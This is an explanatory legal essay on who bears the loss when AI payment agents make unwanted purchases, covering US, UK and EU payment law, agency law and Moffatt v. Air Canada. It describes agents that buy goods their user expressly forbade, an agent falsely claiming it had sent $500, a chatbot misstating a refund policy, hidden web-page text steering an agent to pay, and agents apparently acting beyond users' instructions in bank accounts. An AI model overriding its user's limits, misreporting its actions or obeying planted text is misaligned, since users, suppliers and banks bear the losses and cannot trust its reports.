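Lawyers disagree about how clear the law is. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm's June 2026 briefing, treats it as largely settled. It says a user who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for the payments that follow, unless the user had told the bank to stop accepting those payments or the bank broke its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the trade group for US retail banks, says how this rule applies to AI is "unclear, at best". The association's doubts deserve some weight because its members would save money if Goodwin is right.

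The definition also requires that the consumer received no benefit, so a user who keeps what the agent bought has a weak claim, whatever the agent's legal status.

When a customer reports an unauthorised transfer, the bank has to prove that the customer authorised it. The bank generally has ten business days to investigate, and must provisionally credit the account if it needs longer. It may therefore credit the $29 to the customer, then take it back a few weeks later if it decides that the exception applies.

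The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warns that banks could end up covering the losses from agents' mistakes. It says the "errors" a bank must correct include incorrect transfers as well as unauthorised ones, and gives the hypothetical example of an agent ordering 260 chicken nuggets. The shirt purchase doesn't seem to fit the category of incorrect transfers, since the bank sent the shop the exact amount it had charged.

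Fraud complicates the exception. If a criminal builds a fake shopping agent to collect card numbers, the resulting transfers are unauthorised, because the criminal obtained the card details by deceiving the consumer. It is less clear whether a transfer is unauthorised when hidden text on a web page causes a genuine agent to make it. The consumer willingly gave that agent the card details, and the outsider who caused the payment never had them.

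### Credit cards and the shop's loss

Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, limits a US cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50. A charge is authorised if the person who made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card. Goodwin thinks this definition arguably covers charges by an agent that goes beyond its instructions. The bankers' white paper cites a 2001 Connecticut appeal in which a cardholder accepted $25 a month to let someone else be a secondary user of the account. The cardholder could not call the charges unauthorised because he had benefited from the arrangement.

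Credit card users can also dispute a charge, whether or not the agent had authority, for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The user could refuse the parcel, or send the shirt back unworn, and dispute the $29 on that ground. The user does not have to pay the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. PYMNTS also reports, from The Clearing House's November conference, that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase.

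If the user wins the dispute, the issuer credits the account and tries to recover the money. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that for unauthorised charges, the issuer generally reimburses the cardholder first. Under the card networks' rules, it may then be able to shift the loss to the acquirer, the bank that handles the shop's card payments. The acquirer normally passes the cost on to the shop. Goodwin expects the same in disputes over unwanted goods.

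This is hard on a shop that received a valid order, sent the right shirt and never saw the instruction not to buy. Goodwin warns that customers who just dislike what an agent chose have a reason to describe the problem as non-acceptance, and that shops with many disputes risk penalties or losing the ability to take cards. Large retailers can use contracts to make agent platforms cover such losses, but small ones rarely have the bargaining power.

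The major card networks also promise cardholders zero liability for unauthorised charges, which goes further than the law requires. But the promise covers only unauthorised charges, so this protection too depends on whether the agent had authority.

### Business accounts and Article 4A

Suppose instead that a café owner wants a shirt for the staff, gives the agent access to the café's bank account, and again tells it not to buy. The agent pays the shop by transfer anyway. Regulation E protects only consumers' accounts, so it does not cover the café's. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs business payment orders and all wire transfers, according to Goodwin, and every state has adopted it in nearly identical form.

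Under Article 4A, a bank and its customer can agree in advance on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a code or a signing key. If the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the payment order generally binds the customer, even if nobody with authority approved it.

The café therefore pays and must ask the shop or the agent's provider for its money back. A business can avoid liability if it proves that the order came neither from someone it had entrusted with payments nor from someone who got access through a source it controlled. That is hard to prove for an owner who gave the agent the key. The result would be the same for a $290,000 transfer, so the limits and separate approvals described earlier matter most for business accounts.

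### Consent and refunds in the United Kingdom

The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 treat a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it, in the form and by the procedure agreed with the bank. The payer can consent in advance to a series of payments. If a payment was unauthorised, the bank normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day after learning of it. The bank has to prove that a disputed payment was authorised, and a record that somebody used the card correctly is not necessarily enough.

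The user in the shirt case can argue that they never consented to the purchase and expressly ruled it out. The bank can reply that the user approved a standing connection weeks earlier, and so allowed the agent to consent on their behalf. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), by the British law firm Ashfords, argues that a payment can pass the bank's authentication checks and still fall outside what the user in substance allowed. In a July 2026 consultation on payment rules, the government asked whether agents require changes to the law on authentication, consent and liability.

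If the payment was unauthorised, the bank pays first and can try to recover the money from the shop through the card network. Even if the user was grossly negligent with the card details, the Regulations remove their liability for most online purchases unless they acted fraudulently.

If the payment was authorised, the bank owes nothing, but a user in the UK or EU can usually return the shirt and get the $29 back without having to prove what they told the agent. UK consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the return postage. EU consumers have the same right under the Consumer Rights Directive. The right doesn't cover flights, hotel rooms for particular dates or made-to-order goods, which are among the more expensive things an agent could buy by mistake.

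British banks must reimburse many customers whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer. The rules assume that the fraudster deceived a person, so it is unclear whether they cover a customer when the fraudster deceived the customer's agent instead.

### Claims against the agent's provider

The company that provides the agent looks most at fault for the shirt, since its system received the instruction and did not follow it. Goodwin writes that US payment statutes do not settle disputes between a user and such a company. Courts would apply common-law principles to what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

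The shirt is a relatively easy case because the user expressly forbade the purchase. Goodwin gives a harder one, in which an agent books a connecting flight that meets every condition the user set but leaves the passenger only one hour to clear customs and check in the bags again. The user could argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable, and the provider could answer that the user never stated that condition.

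Who bears the loss depends largely on whether the provider has agreed to act as the user's legal agent. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood (2025) urge providers to consider this before their product makes an error, such as buying 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. A legal agent owes its principal duties such as loyalty, obedience and care. Without that relationship, users have to rely mainly on terms of service that the provider wrote.

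People at the symposium behind the bankers' white paper doubted that consumers could get much protection from such terms. Many online services also require arbitration and prevent customers from suing as a group, so a provider that caused 10,000 unwanted $29 purchases might never face a claim for the full $290,000. Users who build their own agents may have no provider to claim from.

### When an agent's promise binds its principal

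When an agent promises money that it can't pay, the supplier will want to hold the principal to the deal. Under ordinary agency law, a principal is bound if the agent had actual authority, meaning that the principal had expressly or implicitly told it that it could make the deal. Apparent authority also binds the principal. It exists when something the principal said or did leads the supplier to reasonably believe that the agent may make the deal. The agent's own assurances are not enough to create apparent authority.

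Suppose the company that wants shelves introduces its agent to the carpenter as its buyer, but has privately told the agent not to agree to anything above $1,000. The agent agrees to $1,800. The company is probably bound, because its introduction gave the carpenter good reason to trust the agent, and the carpenter could not have known about the limit. The carpenter's case would be much weaker if every email had carried a notice that orders count only with a purchase order number. It would also be weak if the company had never mentioned the agent and the carpenter had only the agent's word.

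Agency law may not apply to software at all. The bankers' white paper points out that the standard US definition of agency requires the agent to consent to its role. That definition comes from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law. A comment in the *Restatement* also describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On this view, the agent's email to the carpenter is the company's own email. That could make the promise easier to enforce, because the company could not argue that a separate agent had exceeded its powers.

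Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that most states have adopted, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human knew of or reviewed what they did. A program can also form one with a person. A company therefore can't avoid a contract merely by showing that nobody on its staff saw the order. But the supplier still has to show that the company is responsible for the program's act. The federal E-SIGN Act explicitly requires that the electronic agent's action be legally attributable to the person who would be bound.

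An owner might instead argue that the deal was an obvious mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a version of this argument in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault led trading programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The platform cancelled the trades, but the court held that it had no right to do so. To decide whether one side knew of the other's mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. It could do this because the program always gave the same output for the same input. Nobody at the shelf company wrote the agent's $1,800 offer in advance, so there is no equivalent moment at which to examine what someone knew.

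A supplier also needs to find a principal. This could have been difficult after Gaskell's catering order, because the event's page named no human organiser. When a person falsely claims authority to make a deal, the supplier can usually recover its loss from that person. But an AI agent has no money and is not a legal person, so a supplier who can't connect the promise to a principal has nobody to claim from.

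### False statements and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

"I have sent the $500" is a statement of fact, so the carpenter might have a claim for misrepresentation even if the company never agreed to an advance. The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even if they had already travelled. Its reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew, and then applied for the reduction, which the airline refused.

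Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot provided. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer, and that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. The airline had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

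The carpenter could similarly argue that the company chose to let the agent write on its behalf, that the statement was false, and that the carpenter bought timber because of it. The carpenter would claim what they lost by believing the email, such as the $350 of timber cut to odd lengths, and not necessarily the $500. The company would probably answer that a careful tradesperson waits for the money before cutting.

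*Moffatt* gives the carpenter modest support. It is a small-claims decision that doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a business describing its own policy to a customer. Courts may hesitate to find the same duty of care towards a supplier. But its reasoning about responsibility isn't unusual. Later the same month, a regional court in Kiel, Germany, held a business information service responsible for a false report about a company, even though its software had produced the report automatically.

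### Agents inside US bank accounts

On 22 October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that major US banks were detecting unauthorised AI agents in customers' accounts. Her unnamed sources said some agents had tried to do things that appeared independent of the user's instructions, and some had contacted banks' call centres. One official described the industry's concerns as grave, and executives called the situation horrifying.

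"Unauthorised" here mostly meant that the bank had not authorised the agent's access. Typically, a customer had given an agent their login and permission to use it, but the bank's terms required customers to log in themselves. A payment made this way could still be what the customer wanted.

The report does not document any specific transfer, name a customer who lost money or give a total loss. The word "appear" matters because the sources said many banks cannot tell whether the user directed an agent's activity. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", but Mills's sources said it had begun blocking third-party agents. Both statements can be true if the bank was blocking agents as a precaution, or if it doesn't regard an agent with the customer's permission as rogue.

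JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citi were also restricting agents, and banks were rewriting their terms of service. A Chase spokesperson said customers should not give anyone their usernames and passwords. Most banks have approved or are moving towards read-only access, which would let an agent view an account but not pay from it. Some are planning how to secure accounts and restore customers' access after a serious incident.

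Benton explains that an agreement can't raise Regulation E's limits, so a bank can't charge customers more for unauthorised transfers just by changing its terms of service. Customers can still lose that protection under the exception for people who hand over their credentials. A customer who notices an agent misbehaving should therefore contact the bank as well as the agent's provider, and tell the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments. Transfers that the agent makes after that notice can count as unauthorised.

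Mills does not report a response from regulators, but US officials had raised the general problem earlier in the year. In June, Representative Bill Foster asked whether the country was ready with "legal certainty" about payments that go wrong because of an agent, according to Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). In September, Federal Reserve Governor Christopher Waller said trust around authentication, liability and fraud would be critical before more autonomous payments became widespread, according to webindia123's *Agentic commerce could significantly reshape payments as adoption scales* (2026).

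### The dispute over who should pay

Banks expect customers to come to them first, whoever caused the problem. Serge Elkiner of Early Warning Services, a payments company owned by banks, gave Payments Dive the example of a customer who asks an agent for a navy T-shirt and gets a red one. The customer calls the bank and then the shop, and neither has a record of that customer placing the order. Banks also object that regulators examine them regularly but mostly deal with AI developers only after harm occurs. Some people at the bankers' symposium argued that a bank should not be liable if it didn't know that a third party was using an agent.

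The bankers' association suggested private rules instead of immediate legislation. The rules would resemble those of the card networks and bind developers, shops and banks. Other ideas from its symposium included licensing AI providers and requiring them to post bonds to cover consumers' losses. Critics replied that licences are a heavy burden on startups. Getting money transmission licences across the US can cost more than $1 million and take two years.

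Shops object that they filled a valid order and should not pay for an instruction they never saw. They can reduce disputes by showing their terms to the user before the agent completes a purchase, as Goodwin recommends, but this would not have helped in the case of the shirt.

Companies that build agents can argue that customers are better off with some errors than without the service. PayPal's Michelle Gill told Payments Dive that a well-trained agent will arguably make fewer mistakes than a person, and that existing systems were designed for human mistakes. Ashfords says that making providers pay for every unexpected outcome could make useful automation uneconomic. It also accepts that agents would be hard to trust if users had to pay for everything that was technically permitted.

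A New York enforcement attorney made the clearest case for making providers pay, saying at The Clearing House's conference that they should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS. Two consumer groups, the National Consumer Law Center and the Consumer Federation of America, took part in the bankers' symposium, but its rules prevented the white paper from attributing views to them. The National Consumer Law Center has supported extending the Electronic Fund Transfer Act to payments that fraudsters trick consumers into making, though covering an agent's own mistakes would extend the Act further.

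The attorney's position is convincing in the case of the shirt. Only the provider had both the instruction and the power to block the order, and a company that pays for such errors has a reason to fix them. The argument is weaker for the one-hour flight connection, where a clearer request might have prevented the problem, or if the shop received a signed record of the user's limits and ignored it. AP2 can supply such a record as evidence, but Luitel notes that it does not determine who bears the loss.

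Even if the provider should pay in the end, it makes sense for somebody else to refund the user first, because nobody will go to arbitration over $29. Card issuers already do this for fraud and then recover the money through the network. Agent providers have mostly been outside that system. Visa now requires them to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce the user's limits and keep records, according to a Goodwin briefing. The briefing mentions network fines for breaking these rules, but no duty to reimburse the bank or the shop.
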